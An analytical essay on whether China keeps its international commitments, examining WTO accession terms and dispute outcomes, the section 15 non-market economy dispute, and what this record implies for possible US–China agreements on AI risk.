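# China's record of keeping international commitments in trade, territory and Hong Kong

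## The argument from China's record, and what counts as a broken promise

Whether the People's Republic of China keeps its international commitments has long been disputed in diplomacy, trade policy and international law. A commitment here is any undertaking by a state about its own future conduct, legally binding or not. Critics, many of them American, usually cite three cases: the terms on which China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules of world trade; the Spratly Islands, a disputed group of reefs in the South China Sea where China built artificial islands; and Hong Kong, the British colony that returned to Chinese rule in 1997. The Chinese government replies that it honours its treaties and that the United States is the one withdrawing from treaties. The dispute extended to AI in 2026, when Washington and Beijing returned to the subject of AI risks and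 American commentators asked whether China would keep any agreement it signed.

Defense One's *China's Credibility Problem* (2019) gives a compact version of the critics' case. A podcast from USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, credits the essay to Jacob Stokes, then the institute's senior policy analyst for China. Stokes cited four areas. On Hong Kong, Beijing had agreed with Britain that the city would keep the rule of law and a partly elected government for 50 years, and Stokes thought its response to the protests of 2014 and 2019 showed how little it meant this. In the South China Sea, China deployed missiles after its leader, Xi Jinping, stood beside President Obama in September 2015 and said China did not intend to militarize the artificial islands. In the same appearance, Xi said the two governments would not support online theft of intellectual property, but within months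 private security firms were reporting such hacking by China. On trade, the Obama and Trump administrations had both concluded that China was falling short of its WTO terms. Stokes worried that after enough repetitions, anyone in Washington who favours a new agreement will struggle to explain why this time is different.

Miles Yu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a longer and harsher version of the list for The Washington Times (2025). He left out hacking and added the border agreements with India and the conventions on refugees and torture. Yu argues that China uses the same method in every case, signing to gain entry or time, taking the benefit, and then reinterpreting the obligation until nothing remains of it.

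Yu does not discuss AI, and writers who do tend to rely on one part of China's record. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from trade, where they say China takes the benefits of agreements and uses state power to fend off enforcement. They conclude that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it "intends to cheat". They expect American law to hold American firms to a treaty while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese firms ignore it. They support the trade claim with only one article, on the decline of the American telephone-equipment maker Lucent, and their examples of arms-control cheating are German and Soviet. Browne (2026), in *China’s maritime playbook for AI*, relies on China's conduct at sea. China dismissed a 2016 ruling against its maritime claims as a scrap of paper and kept pressuring the Philippines,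 so Browne is skeptical of Beijing's offer of AI as a public good for smaller countries.

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the White House under President Biden, uses neither. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he bases his case on arms control, where he calls China's record of compliance poor but gives no examples. Stokes returned to the subject with Daniel Remler in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security. This time they cite only the 2015 hacking deal, and they treat it as a reason to be vigilant while still wanting the talks to go ahead.

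### The argument in four premises

Put together from these writers, the full argument looks like this:

Premise 1: In each case on the list, China made a commitment.

Premise 2: In each case, China broke that commitment.

Premise 3: The cases fairly represent how China treats its commitments.

Premise 4: Commitments about AI resemble the listed ones in the respects that matter.

Conclusion: China will probably break its commitments about AI.

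This is an argument from past cases to a future one, so its conclusion is only likely even if all four premises are true. It can also fail at different points, and different evidence is relevant to each.

Premise 1 depends on the accession protocol (the treaty that set the terms of China's WTO entry in December 2001), the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, and the exact words Xi used in 2015. Critics tend to rush this step, but they should read the wording closely, because a leader who says that a country "does not intend" to do something is describing a present intention, and people can reasonably disagree about how much that promises. Premise 2 requires comparing those texts with what China then did. In trade, that means checking the WTO terms one at a time, because a country can keep some and break others.

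The evidence relevant to Premise 3 is mostly about cases that are not on the list, such as the treaties that fixed China's land borders with its neighbours, or its promises to buy American goods. Suppose a state has made several hundred commitments. A critic could write the same list of four broken commitments whether the state broke only those four or nearly all of them, so the list alone doesn't show how often the state breaks its commitments. The worry here is selection bias, the error that occurs when the outcome of a case affects whether anyone picks it for study.

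The listed cases may have more in common than China's involvement. According to a European Parliament research briefing, *China’s compliance with selected fields of international law* (2021), accusations of breach tend to concern territory and what Beijing sees as its national security. In fields such as human rights and climate, China usually limits what it signs up to, so that it does not formally break its word. This suggests the list overstates how often China breaks commitments in general, but it also means that some of China's compliance took little effort. The prediction about AI therefore depends on whether Beijing treats AI as a matter of national security, and McGuire is sure it does.

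The AI writers disagree most about premise 4. McGuire thinks China would be unlikely to abide by an agreement that slowed its AI development, and that nobody could verify (check for themselves) whether it was complying. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* replies that this treats a dialogue on reducing risks as an arms control negotiation. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents, which does not limit anyone's models. It is far from obvious how well China's record on industrial subsidies predicts whether it would keep an agreement about a warning line.

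### Treaties and pledges

Stokes's list mixes binding treaties with political pledges. A treaty, such as the accession protocol or the Joint Declaration, is a written agreement that states intend to be governed by international law. Xi's remarks of September 2015 were a political pledge, which is a public commitment with no legal force.

Under article 26 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. This basic rule of treaty law, known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), does not cover political pledges. Suppose a president says at a press conference that the government has no plans to raise a bridge toll for foreign lorries, and the toll goes up two years later. The neighbouring country may feel cheated, and fewer people will believe the president's next such statement, but there is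 no treaty to enforce.

So a critic who cares about credibility can fairly count a dropped pledge against China. But the critic should also count the pledges China kept, and should not call the dropped one a violation of international law.

### Four things a state can do with a commitment

"Broke its word" covers several kinds of conduct, and an invented case helps to separate them. Two countries lie on opposite shores of a lake. The eastern country promises by treaty to run a daily ferry so that people on the western shore can reach its hospital.

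*Compliance* means doing what a commitment requires, for whatever reason. If the ferry sails daily only because it makes money, the eastern country is still complying.

*Breach* is conduct that a commitment in force forbids, or failure to do what it requires. The ferry sails three days a week.

*Circumvention* means keeping to the wording of a promise while defeating its purpose. For example, an operator that promised a daily ferry might run it at three in the morning from a pier that no road reaches.

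*Repudiation* is a declaration that the commitment no longer binds, or that it no longer gives the other party any say. For example, the eastern government might announce that the treaty has lapsed, or that the ferry will keep running but the timetable is now for it alone to decide and the western country should stop asking about it.

In that last version the boats still sail, so a government can repudiate a commitment and still keep it. A government may also breach a treaty for years while praising it at every anniversary. Of the cases on the list, this distinction matters most for Hong Kong, because what Beijing did in the city is a separate question from what it said about Britain's standing to complain.

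Circumvention is the hardest of the four to classify as kept, partly kept or broken. The western country will say that a ferry at three in the morning violates the good faith required by article 26. The eastern country's lawyers will reply that the treaty doesn't specify a time. Dodge and Hochberg, when they accuse China of "ignoring or avoiding" the burdens of trade agreements, treat breach and circumvention together, though the remedies are different. Tighter drafting would have settled the ferry's timetable, but it doesn't stop a state from ignoring the text altogether. In that case, the other side needs a way to detect the breach and impose consequences for it.

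It also matters whether other states can tell that a country has abandoned a commitment. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* contrasts two historical cases, neither involving China. Japan openly left the naval limitation system in 1934 and then built warships without regard to its limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street judges the Soviet case worse because the states that complied were unaware of the violation. It fears the same could happen with AI, where a research programme that breaks an agreement may look just like one that keeps it. R Street counts both cases as defection, which is a little loose, because many treaties let a party leave after giving notice, and a state that uses such a clause has not broken its promise, even if other parties object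 to its leaving.

### Insincerity and changes of mind

A state that breaks a commitment may never have meant to keep it, or it may have meant to and later changed its mind. Suppose an eastern state signs a treaty to run a ferry to its western neighbor. The minister who signs may already have sold the boat. Or the state may run the ferry for fifteen years, until fuel prices triple and a new government cancels it. The harm to a patient stranded on the western shore is the same in both cases.

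In Defense One, Stokes raises the question of whether China intended to keep its commitments, but treats intent as at most secondary because the result is the same for American and allied policymakers. That seems right for a complaint about past conduct, but the argument about AI is a forecast, and intent matters a good deal to a forecast. If China signs agreements it has no intention of honouring, its signature on an AI agreement carries no information, and other governments should rely only on what they can inspect for themselves. If it signs in earnest and drops commitments once they become burdensome, its signature gives some assurance for a while. It would then be useful to ask what made the earlier commitments burdensome and how soon the same could happen with AI. A government that believed China signs in earnest might still want a short-term agreement with a review date.

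Most of the critics prefer the first account. Stephen Ezell of ITIF, a Washington technology-policy think tank, writes in *20 Years After Joining, China Still Shirks WTO Commitments* that China's actions show it "never intended to keep those promises". Yu attributes the pattern to doctrine rather than gradual drift. But both infer the original intention from later conduct, which fits a change of mind just as well. Stokes does the same with Hong Kong, inferring from events in 2014 and 2019 that China was insincere in the 1984 agreement. Better evidence would be a breach very soon after signing, or preparations for one already under way at the time. By that test, the hacking pledge looks like the strongest of Stokes's four cases, since reports of violations began within months.

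Not everyone who dealt with Beijing expected bad faith. In Malaysiakini's *China's leaders can't be trusted*, a former governor of Hong Kong recalls that Percy Cradock, once Britain's ambassador to China, thought its leaders thuggish but "men of their word". The governor quotes this to show how wrong Cradock was, but it is still evidence that an experienced diplomat with a low opinion of China's leaders believed their promises.

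McGuire expects China to ignore an AI safety agreement under present conditions, but thinks it would be far more likely to comply if the United States had a wide lead in AI and Beijing feared detection and reprisal. This makes compliance depend on circumstances, so his position fits neither account neatly. If he is right, China's past record matters less than the conditions under which it signs the next agreement. Yu's explanation is communism itself, which should produce broken commitments nearly everywhere. A costly commitment that China has kept for decades would be harder to explain on Yu's view than on McGuire's.

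### China's account of itself

The Chinese government describes its record very differently. *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office in June 2026, says that China belongs to almost every intergovernmental body open to all states, has signed more than 600 conventions and amendments, and has been "fulfilling its treaty obligations in good faith". That phrase echoes article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The white paper also says that China defends the WTO and has paid its assessed UN contributions in full.

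Beijing has made this argument for years. *Rules for Thee, but Not for Me*, a hostile 2025 study from the Jamestown Foundation, collects official statements going back to Xi's speech at the World Economic Forum in January 2017, where he urged governments to "honor promises and abide by rules". The study argues that China's conduct, above all in the South China Sea, does not match these statements, and that foreign governments should judge China by its conduct alone. That advice is sound, and it applies to the white paper too. The six hundred signatures don't establish how many of those commitments China kept. Paying UN dues is conduct, but it demands little of a country that gains influence by paying.

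The white paper also accuses "a certain major power", plainly the United States, of withdrawing from international organizations and agreements and paralysing the WTO's system for settling disputes. Stokes anticipated this argument in 2019, when Chinese officials were already citing US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate accord, but declined to argue the merits. Yu does argue them in The Washington Times, writing that when democracies break agreements, courts and legislatures resist and governments pay penalties or withdraw openly, whereas the Chinese Communist Party accepts no law above itself. Yu's argument has some merit, but the WTO charge is hard for Yu to answer, because a system for settling disputes is the kind of institution that is supposed to resist such breaches.

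Even if the counter-charge were fully true, it would not weaken the four premises, because a broken American promise does not make China more likely to keep its own. It would broaden the lesson, however. If powerful states in general drop commitments that have become burdensome, the Chinese cases are a reason for caution about any AI agreement between great powers, and Beijing has as much reason to worry about Washington's promises as Washington has about Beijing's.

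Paul Reichler, the American lawyer who argued the Philippines' case against China, told Browne he has no doubt that China violates international law. But he said it generally goes to great trouble to justify its actions under that law, because its standing abroad depends on it. Beijing therefore usually responds to an accusation by saying that it did not breach the rule or that the court had no jurisdiction. Much of the argument over the individual cases is about whether those responses are valid.

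## What China agreed to when it joined the WTO, and how far it complied

China joined the WTO on December 11, 2001, fifteen years after it applied to re-enter the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). *Request for Comments and Notice of Public Hearing Concerning China's Compliance* (2026), from the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), identifies three sets of documents that contain China's terms of membership: the accession protocol with its annexes, a report by the working party of members that negotiated with China, and the general WTO agreements. The working party report reads like meeting minutes, but the protocol makes many of its paragraphs binding. So in trade, critics can easily establish premise 1, but they have to check premise 2 term by term.

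### Precise terms and vague ones

Tariff commitments are the easiest to check. China's simple average tariff fell from 15.3 per cent in 2001 to 9.9 per cent in 2005, about the level the accession terms required. It reached 7.5 per cent in 2020, lower than China had promised. By January 2005 China had also abolished import quotas, import licences and special tendering rules on 424 products, and in July 2004 it began letting firms trade abroad by registering instead of asking for approval. In services it promised to open 100 sub-sectors by 2007, compared with an average of 54 opened by developing countries and 108 by developed countries.

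China also accepted obligations that most members do not have, which trade lawyers call "WTO-plus". Most members may tax their exports as they please, but China promised to abolish all export taxes except on 84 listed products, each with a maximum rate. It promised that officials would not require foreign firms to hand over technology in return for permission to import or invest. It also promised that state-owned firms would buy and sell on commercial considerations alone, without government influence over their decisions. China agreed to repeated reviews of its compliance during its first decade as a member. It also accepted weaker rights in anti-dumping cases, where other members could use special methods against it.

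Some of these terms are far easier to test than others. Anyone with a customs schedule can check whether China taxes the export of a mineral that is not on the list. The clause on state firms is harder to test because it depends on why a firm chose a supplier. Suppose a state steel mill buys ore from a domestic mine at 4 per cent above the import price. The manager says that the domestic mine delivers on time, while the foreign miner suspects that the ministry told the mill to buy there. The invoice is consistent with both explanations, and the foreign miner will probably never find out which is true.

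The technology clause forbids officials to demand technology as a condition of approval, but it lets a foreign firm and its Chinese partner agree on a transfer. Where the law requires the foreign firm to have a Chinese partner, the partner can ask for the technology and officials can delay the paperwork until the two firms agree. If the delay is deliberate, this is at least circumvention and probably a breach, but it leaves almost no written evidence. The terms on government purchasing are looser still. China undertook to start negotiating its entry into the WTO's procurement agreement "as soon as possible". It applied at the end of 2007 and was still negotiating more than fifteen years later.

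China did not keep all of the precise terms either. WTO members must regularly report their subsidies to one another. China made its first report in April 2006, covering 2001 to 2004, and listed only central government programmes. It reported no local programmes until July 2016, when it listed 100. Three years later it listed 420. Critics rarely mention this breach, but it matters because other governments can hardly challenge a subsidy they don't know about.

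Early assessments were generous. In *China's Changing Perspective on the WTO*, Gao (2023) reports that the chairman of the WTO's General Council gave China an A+ after its first annual review in 2002, as did WTO director-general Pascal Lamy in 2011. Gao agrees that China passed "with flying colors". But both officials had reason to want such a large accession to look like a success, and a grade awarded after one year mostly measures how fast a government can rewrite its laws. China did that quickly, with the central government reviewing more than 2,300 laws and regulations and local governments more than 190,000.

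### How a dispute runs

A WTO case begins when one government asks another for consultations. If the two governments have not settled after 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel, normally of three trade specialists, and the respondent can delay the panel by only one meeting. The panel hears both sides and writes a report. WTO members then adopt it unless all of them, including the winner, object.

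Until 2019, either side could appeal a panel's ruling on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven. A government that loses gets a "reasonable period of time" to change its measures. The parties agree on the deadline or an arbitrator sets it, with 15 months as the usual maximum. If the winner thinks the loser has still not complied, it can take that question to a panel. As a last step, it can ask for permission to retaliate by raising barriers against the loser's trade by an amount equal to the harm.

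A country that wins a WTO dispute gets no compensation for past losses. In 2006 the United States, the European Union and Canada complained to the WTO about an extra charge that China put on imported car parts. China lost the case and removed the charge in September 2009. That satisfied the ruling, and China owed nothing for the four years in which it had collected the charge. Whether China broke a commitment and whether it obeyed the ruling that followed are therefore separate questions in every case, though critics tend to focus on the first and defenders on the second.

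Appeals at the WTO have mostly stopped working. The United States refused to let other members fill vacancies on the Appellate Body, which lost its quorum in December 2019. By late September 2026 Washington had blocked the selection of new members 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stop the case by appealing to a tribunal with no members. In 2020 China, the European Union and a group of other members agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators instead. China joined voluntarily, and in doing so gave up an easy way to escape rulings it disliked in disputes with the rest of the group.

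### China as a respondent

James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu counted the WTO complaints against China in *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO* (2018), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. They found 41 complaints, which came to 27 separate disputes because several governments often complain about the same measure. Of these disputes, 22 had ended. The complainant did not press its case in one of them, and China took some step towards opening its market in the other 21.

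Some of these disputes never reached a ruling. In 2004, four months after the United States complained, China agreed to withdraw a tax rebate that favoured domestic semiconductors. In cases that were decided, China usually lost on at least some of the claims, and the United States says it won every case it brought that a panel decided. China never faced WTO-authorized retaliation in its first two decades as a member.

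China has a respectable record of taking some step to comply with WTO rulings, although that is a low standard. The United States returned to a panel over Chinese duties on American electrical steel and again over duties on American chicken. Both times the panel found that China's revised duties still broke the rules. China had already ended the steel duties by the time of that ruling, and it lifted the chicken duties within weeks of the other, but both sets had been in force for years.

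#### Rare earths

Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, and in 2012 China mined the great majority of the world's supply. It restricted exports with taxes and quotas. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained in March 2012.

An earlier dispute over other raw materials had settled much of the law. In that case, China defended its export restrictions under article XX of the GATT, which lets members depart from the rules for purposes such as conserving natural resources. The Appellate Body ruled in January 2012 that China could not use this defence for its export taxes, because the clause in the accession protocol doesn't refer to article XX. Officials in Beijing had believed the exceptions would apply, according to Gao. China's delegation protested that the ruling created "a two tier membership", and a former Chinese trade official wrote that it made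 China a second-class citizen.

The rare earths panel reached the same conclusion about the taxes in March 2014. It was willing to consider the conservation defence for the quotas, but found that China had designed them to serve its own manufacturers. The Appellate Body upheld the outcome in August. China ended the quotas in January 2015 and the taxes on May 1, a day before its deadline.

China's grievance has something to it. Another member could have taxed the same exports without breaking any rule. But China had signed the clause and negotiated its own list of exceptions to it, so this was a breach of a precise term, followed by timely obedience to the ruling. (When China restricted rare earths again in 2025 it used export licences, which it justified by national security.)

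China also complied narrowly. It had now lost twice over the same sentence of its protocol, yet it did not remove all the other export taxes that broke it. In July 2016 the United States had to bring a new case over export taxes on more minerals, including cobalt, copper and tin.

#### Electronic payments

When a customer pays by bank card, a network such as Visa or Mastercard passes the transaction between the shop's bank and the customer's. In China one company, China UnionPay, did this for cards in the domestic currency. In September 2010 the United States complained that China had broken a promise to let foreign networks compete by December 2006.

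In July 2012 the panel rejected the American claim that UnionPay held a monopoly over all domestic card transactions. But it found that China had broken its commitments, including by requiring every bank card issued in the country to carry UnionPay's logo and every payment terminal to accept UnionPay's cards. Neither side appealed, and China had until July 2013 to comply.

China then said it had complied, but a foreign card network needed a licence to operate, and China had no procedure for granting one. The government announced in 2015 that it would open the market, published rules in 2016 and set out how to apply in 2017. An American Express joint venture received the first foreign licence in June 2020. By the time Mastercard's joint venture received its licence in November 2023, most Chinese shoppers were paying with their phones. That licence came more than ten years after the deadline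 and almost seventeen years after the date in the original commitment.

In April 2025 China's State Council Information Office published *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), a white paper on the trade dispute with Washington. The text printed in Chongqing Daily (2025) lists the two card licences among the benefits of financial opening that China undertook on its own initiative. Calling this opening voluntary is odd, because a treaty had required it since 2006 and a WTO panel had ruled on it in 2012. The card case is the worst of the three for China, and it looks a lot like circumvention, since China withdrew the offending rules while keeping competitors out by other means.

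#### Anti-suit injunctions

The third case concerns Chinese court orders in patent disputes. Phone makers need licences for the patents behind standards such as 4G, and owners of such patents can sue in several countries at once. In 2020 Chinese courts began to issue anti-suit injunctions, which ordered a patent owner not to pursue its case abroad while a Chinese court was dealing with the dispute. An owner who disobeyed faced fines of up to one million yuan a day.

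The European Union complained in February 2022. With no statute to challenge, it had to persuade the panel that a handful of court orders, and official statements praising them, amounted to a policy. The panel accepted that the policy existed but rejected the main European claims about patent rights. The European Union then appealed under the 2020 arrangement. In July 2025 the arbitrators reversed the panel on the central point, holding that a member may not frustrate the patent protection that other members provide in their own territories. They gave China 90 days to comply.

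This case is good evidence that China accepts rulings on appeal when it could have avoided them, but weaker evidence about whether it complies with them. When a government repeals a tax, customs officers stop collecting it. An unwritten policy cannot be repealed, so the only proof that it has ended is that judges continue not to issue the orders.

The argument has since moved to a related practice, in which Chinese courts set worldwide licence fees for patents. C4IP, a lobby group for patent owners, objects to this in *2026 China WTO Compliance Report* (2026), its comments for USTR's next report. A court in Chongqing set such fees in late 2023 in a dispute between the phone maker OPPO and Nokia, despite Nokia's objection. The European Union brought a separate WTO complaint about the practice in January 2025. However, English courts also set worldwide terms for patents of this kind, so the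 practice alone is weak evidence of Chinese bad faith.

### Paper compliance

Two legal scholars who studied China's responses to WTO rulings assessed them differently. In *Paper Compliance* (2014), Timothy Webster argued that China generally changed the laws and regulations it was ruled against on, but that the changes often did little to open the market to foreign firms. In *China's Implementation of the Rulings of the World Trade Organization* (2019), Weihuan Zhou judged the overall record good, and thought that where protection survived, China had mostly used discretion that the rulings left it.

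Webster and Zhou disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Webster examines whether foreign firms can sell more after a ruling, while Zhou examines whether China did what the ruling required, which may be rather little. The electronic payments case fits Webster's account almost perfectly, and the rare earths case fits Zhou's, though Webster was writing before China had removed the rare earth restrictions.

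China's compliance with WTO rulings seems to depend on what the ruling required. China has been fairly reliable at abolishing a tax or quota by a deadline, but much less reliable when officials had to grant approval to a foreign company. It is hard to tell from outside whether this reflects a decision in Beijing or regulators' habit of favoring leading domestic companies, and the payments case fits either explanation.

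### What Washington's own reports concede

American law requires the US Trade Representative (USTR) to report to Congress every year on whether China is keeping its accession commitments. In its *2011 Report To Congress On China's WTO Compliance*, USTR noted that China's key commitments had fallen due by December 2006 and promised to hold China fully accountable as a mature member. By January 2018 the first Trump administration had concluded that the United States "erred in supporting China's entry" on terms that proved ineffective, as the South China Morning Post reported in *US support for China’s 2001 WTO entry a mistake, Trump administration says*.

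This is a different complaint, because if the terms were ineffective, they are partly to blame. Editions from that period say that WTO rules do not directly forbid many of China's most harmful practices.

The March 2026 edition, USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), assesses China's adoption of market-oriented principles separately from its compliance with WTO rules. The executive summary gives about six pages to China's non-market economy and no more than one to its record as a member. Some fifty pages of specific grievances follow, on subjects ranging from industrial subsidies to potatoes. USTR also still finds fault with the rules themselves. In a statement of January 30, 2026, about a case the United States had lost to China, USTR (2026) called existing WTO rules "inadequate to address massive and harmful excess capacity".

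In May, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that some of what Washington has asked China for decades to change is "part and parcel of their political system" (Li, 2026, *US Says Decades of Trying to Convince Beijing to Rectify Trade Practices*). He compared such requests to a foreign government asking Americans to get rid of the Republican Party. Asked whether the administration was giving up on comprehensive reform, he said that it mostly was.

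This seriously weakens the charge of breach, because a practice that no commitment forbids cannot break one, even if it closes factories abroad. Yet writers on the subject often confuse harm with breach. *USTR Report Criticizes WTO Compliance by China* (Finn, 2025), a law firm's summary of the USTR report published in January 2025, lists China's "state-led, non-market approach" among its violations of WTO rules. Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, had been more careful in the announcement of that report, saying that this approach runs counter to the "norms and principles" of the WTO (USTR, 2025). The latest complaints mix the two again. The Star's *US criticises China's WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026) reports that a senior American trade official complained that Beijing was seeking global dominance of entire industries while keeping a non-market system.

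A critic could reply that some of the vague commitments do cover the economic system. If ministries routinely tell state firms what to buy, China is breaking its promise to let those firms make purchases on commercial considerations, even if nobody can prove it before a WTO panel. This seems right, but the argument rests on plausibility, which is much weaker support for finding a breach than a ruling would be.

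The other reply is that everyone expected China to become a market economy, and that China took the benefits of membership on that understanding. The ministers who founded the WTO declared in 1994 that it would rest on open, market-oriented policies, but their declaration did not oblige members to adopt any particular system. China had also told the other members in 1987 that its reforms aimed at a "planned commodity economy of Chinese style", which was a more qualified goal. Gao reads this phrase as a disguise for "market economy", meant to get past hardliners in the Communist Party. In Gao's account, the leadership wanted market reform in 2001 and treated the WTO rules almost as a manual for it. It began to doubt market reform after 2008, when China came through the financial crisis better than the countries it had been copying. If Gao is right, China changed its mind, and Ezell's claim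 that it never intended to keep its promises is wrong about the period when it made them.

Greer also said that during the first Trump administration, American negotiators sought a broader trade deal that would have covered industrial subsidies. The draft went to the top of the Chinese government and came back with those parts struck out. ITIF (2025) argues that China is not a reliable trade partner because promises to change its practices conflict with its long-term economic strategy. In this case, though, China saw the conflict and refused to make the promise. A government that intended to sign anything and cheat later would have had no reason to remove the subsidy provisions.

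### China's reply

China rejects the American reports. When USTR published its February 2024 edition, the Ministry of Commerce called the accusations false and said that Washington was ignoring China's fulfilment of its WTO promises and distorting its achievements in building a "socialist market economy", according to Prensa Latina (2024). The ministry also said that the charge of "economic coercion" misrepresented lawful trade measures, according to Asia News Network's *US report ignores China’s role in global trade* (2024).

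This is wrong as a blanket denial, because China lost several of the disputes described above under its own accession protocol. The ministry would have a stronger case if it pointed to what China did after losing, and to the American admission that much of the quarrel is about things China never promised. Instead, since 2023 the ministry, known as MOFCOM, has published a yearly report on American compliance with WTO rules, as the United States does on China's. The October 2025 edition accuses the United States of bullying and double standards. The United States has not joined the appeal arrangement that binds China and the European Union. If either China or the United States took its complaints to a WTO panel and won, the loser could still appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

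## The 2016 dispute over China's non-market economy status

In December 2016, China accused the United States and the European Union (EU) of breaking a promise it had received when it joined the WTO. The dispute was over how they calculate anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods. Robert Lighthizer, then US Trade Representative, called it the "most serious litigation matter that we have at the WTO right now", as CNA (2019) reported. Governments opened 1,478 anti-dumping investigations into Chinese goods between 1995 and 2020, almost a quarter of the world total, so a change of method would have affected a lot of trade.

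### Dumping and substitute prices

An exporter dumps a product by selling it abroad for less than its "normal value", which is usually its price in the exporter's home market. The dumping margin is the difference between the two prices as a percentage of the export price. If dumping injures producers in the importing country, its government may charge an extra duty up to the size of the margin.

Suppose a Chinese factory sells a water pump to German buyers for 100 euros and sells the same pump in China for the equivalent of 95. It charges more abroad than at home, so there is no dumping. But investigators may reject the Chinese price because they think the state has kept steel and electricity artificially cheap. They then use the price in a substitute country, say Turkey, where a similar pump sells for 140 euros. The dumping margin is now (140 − 100) ÷ 100, or 40 per cent, and the factory's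 pumps face a duty of up to 40 euros each, even though its prices have not changed.

This is non-market economy treatment. The EU used to compare finished goods in this way, and called the substitute the "analogue country". The US Department of Commerce instead counts the inputs that go into each pump, such as steel, labour and electricity, prices them in the substitute country, and adds overheads and profit. If steel comes to 60, labour and electricity to 45, and overheads and profit to 35, the normal value is again 140. The choice of country matters a lot, since a substitute price of 105 would cut the margin to 5 per cent.

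In American investigations of Chinese goods, final anti-dumping rates averaged 92 per cent in 2001 and 42 per cent in 2002 (Aldonas 2003, *Trade Official Discusses Chinese Trade Problems, Potential*). Some of those exporters may have been dumping by any measure, so the averages don't show how much the non-market economy method added to the rates.

### The wording of section 15

China accepted this treatment in section 15 of its accession protocol, which appears in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001). The relevant parts are short:

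- The opening of paragraph (a) tells the importing country to use either Chinese prices or costs, or a method "not based on a strict comparison" with them, according to two rules.
- Under rule (a)(i), if the Chinese producers "can clearly show" that market economy conditions prevail in their industry, the importing country must use Chinese prices or costs.
- Under rule (a)(ii), if the producers cannot clearly show this, the importing country may use the other method.
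- Under paragraph (d), all of (a) ends once China establishes, under the importing country's own law, that it is a market economy. "In any event", (a)(ii) "shall expire 15 years after the date of accession". If China establishes that one industry runs on market conditions, the "non-market economy provisions" of (a) stop applying to that industry.

Section 15(a)(ii) of China's WTO accession protocol expired on December 11, 2016, 15 years after China joined. The expiry itself is undisputed, but countries disagree about what importing countries could still do in anti-dumping cases after that date.

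China claimed that section 15 required importing countries to stop using substitute prices, whatever they thought of its economy. News reports often described China as demanding the market economy status it had been promised for 2016, but section 15 contains no such promise, and China's foreign ministry didn't claim that it did. Its spokesman said on December 13, 2016 that recognising market economy status and honouring section 15 were "two different things", according to Inside US Trade's *Chinese official calls on countries to honor WTO obligations in NME fight* (2016).

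### The rival readings

China read (a)(ii) as the only clause that let importing countries set Chinese prices aside, so the ordinary anti-dumping rules applied once it expired. Under those rules, investigators who cannot use an exporter's home price use its prices in a third country, or its cost of production plus a profit. The GATT has an old exception for state-run economies, but it describes a country where the state has a complete or nearly complete monopoly of trade and fixes all domestic prices, and China in 2016 was far from meeting that description.

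China could also cite the Appellate Body, which remarked in a 2011 case about steel fasteners that all of paragraph (a) would expire after 15 years. USTR's *Third Party Submission of the United States of America* (2017), which supported the EU, dismissed this as a passing comment that was not needed to decide the case. That objection is fair, since the fasteners dispute was about a different issue.

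USTR had a better argument from the drafting. Paragraph (d) uses "subparagraph (a)" to refer to all of it and "subparagraph (a)(ii)" to set the 15-year limit, so the rest of (a) must have survived, including the opening words that mention a method other than using Chinese prices. China's reading would also make (a)(i) redundant, because a producer has no reason to prove that its industry runs on market conditions if investigators have to use its prices anyway. By May 2018 China had accepted that only (a)(ii) had expired, according to USTR's *Opening Statement of the United States of America at the Third-Party Session* (2018).

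USTR argued that even if most of (a) survived, the expiry changed the burden of proof. Before December 2016, investigators could reject Chinese prices merely because the producers had failed to prove their case. Afterwards, investigators needed positive evidence of their own. This is a sensible reading, but USTR contradicted it elsewhere in the same submission by arguing that China had to demonstrate that market conditions prevailed if it wanted other countries to use its prices. If the burden stayed with China, the expiry changed almost nothing, and it is hard to believe that China bargained for that.

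USTR also argued that the right to reject Chinese prices had never depended on section 15. The GATT measures dumping against a "comparable price, in the ordinary course of trade", and USTR said that a price distorted by the state is not comparable. It pointed out that GATT members had reserved the same right when Poland, Romania and Hungary joined between 1967 and 1973.

China's ambassador to the WTO, Zhang Xiangchen, told the panel that he was "dumbfounded" by this argument. He had attended almost every round of the talks with the Americans, where section 15 was one of the most contentious subjects. *Chinese Ambassador's statement at the Oral Hearing in EU* (2017), a blog post that quotes him, also warns other governments that, under the American theory, investigators could use substitute prices against any WTO member. Zhang's objection is a good one, because if the United States already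 had the right permanently, it had little reason to fight for a clause granting it and even less to accept an expiry date.

### What American officials said at the time

The United States and China settled the wording of section 15 in bilateral talks that ended in November 1999, two years before China joined the WTO. Three months later, Charlene Barshefsky, then US Trade Representative, told Congress that the United States had a guaranteed right to keep using "our current 'non-market economy' methodology" for fifteen years after accession (*USTR Barshefsky Feb. 16 at House Ways and Means Committee*). On the day of the signing, she had told reporters that the special provisions should not exist "in perpetuity".

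*What Exactly Was Promised on the NME Methodology?* (2017), another blog post, suggests that Barshefsky may have chosen the words "our current" carefully, to leave room for a different non-market method later. This is possible, but the reading relies heavily on one adjective. It also fits badly with testimony to Congress in 2003 by Aldonas, a senior Commerce official, who said the provision allowed the United States to treat China as a non-market economy and use the method "through the year 2016".

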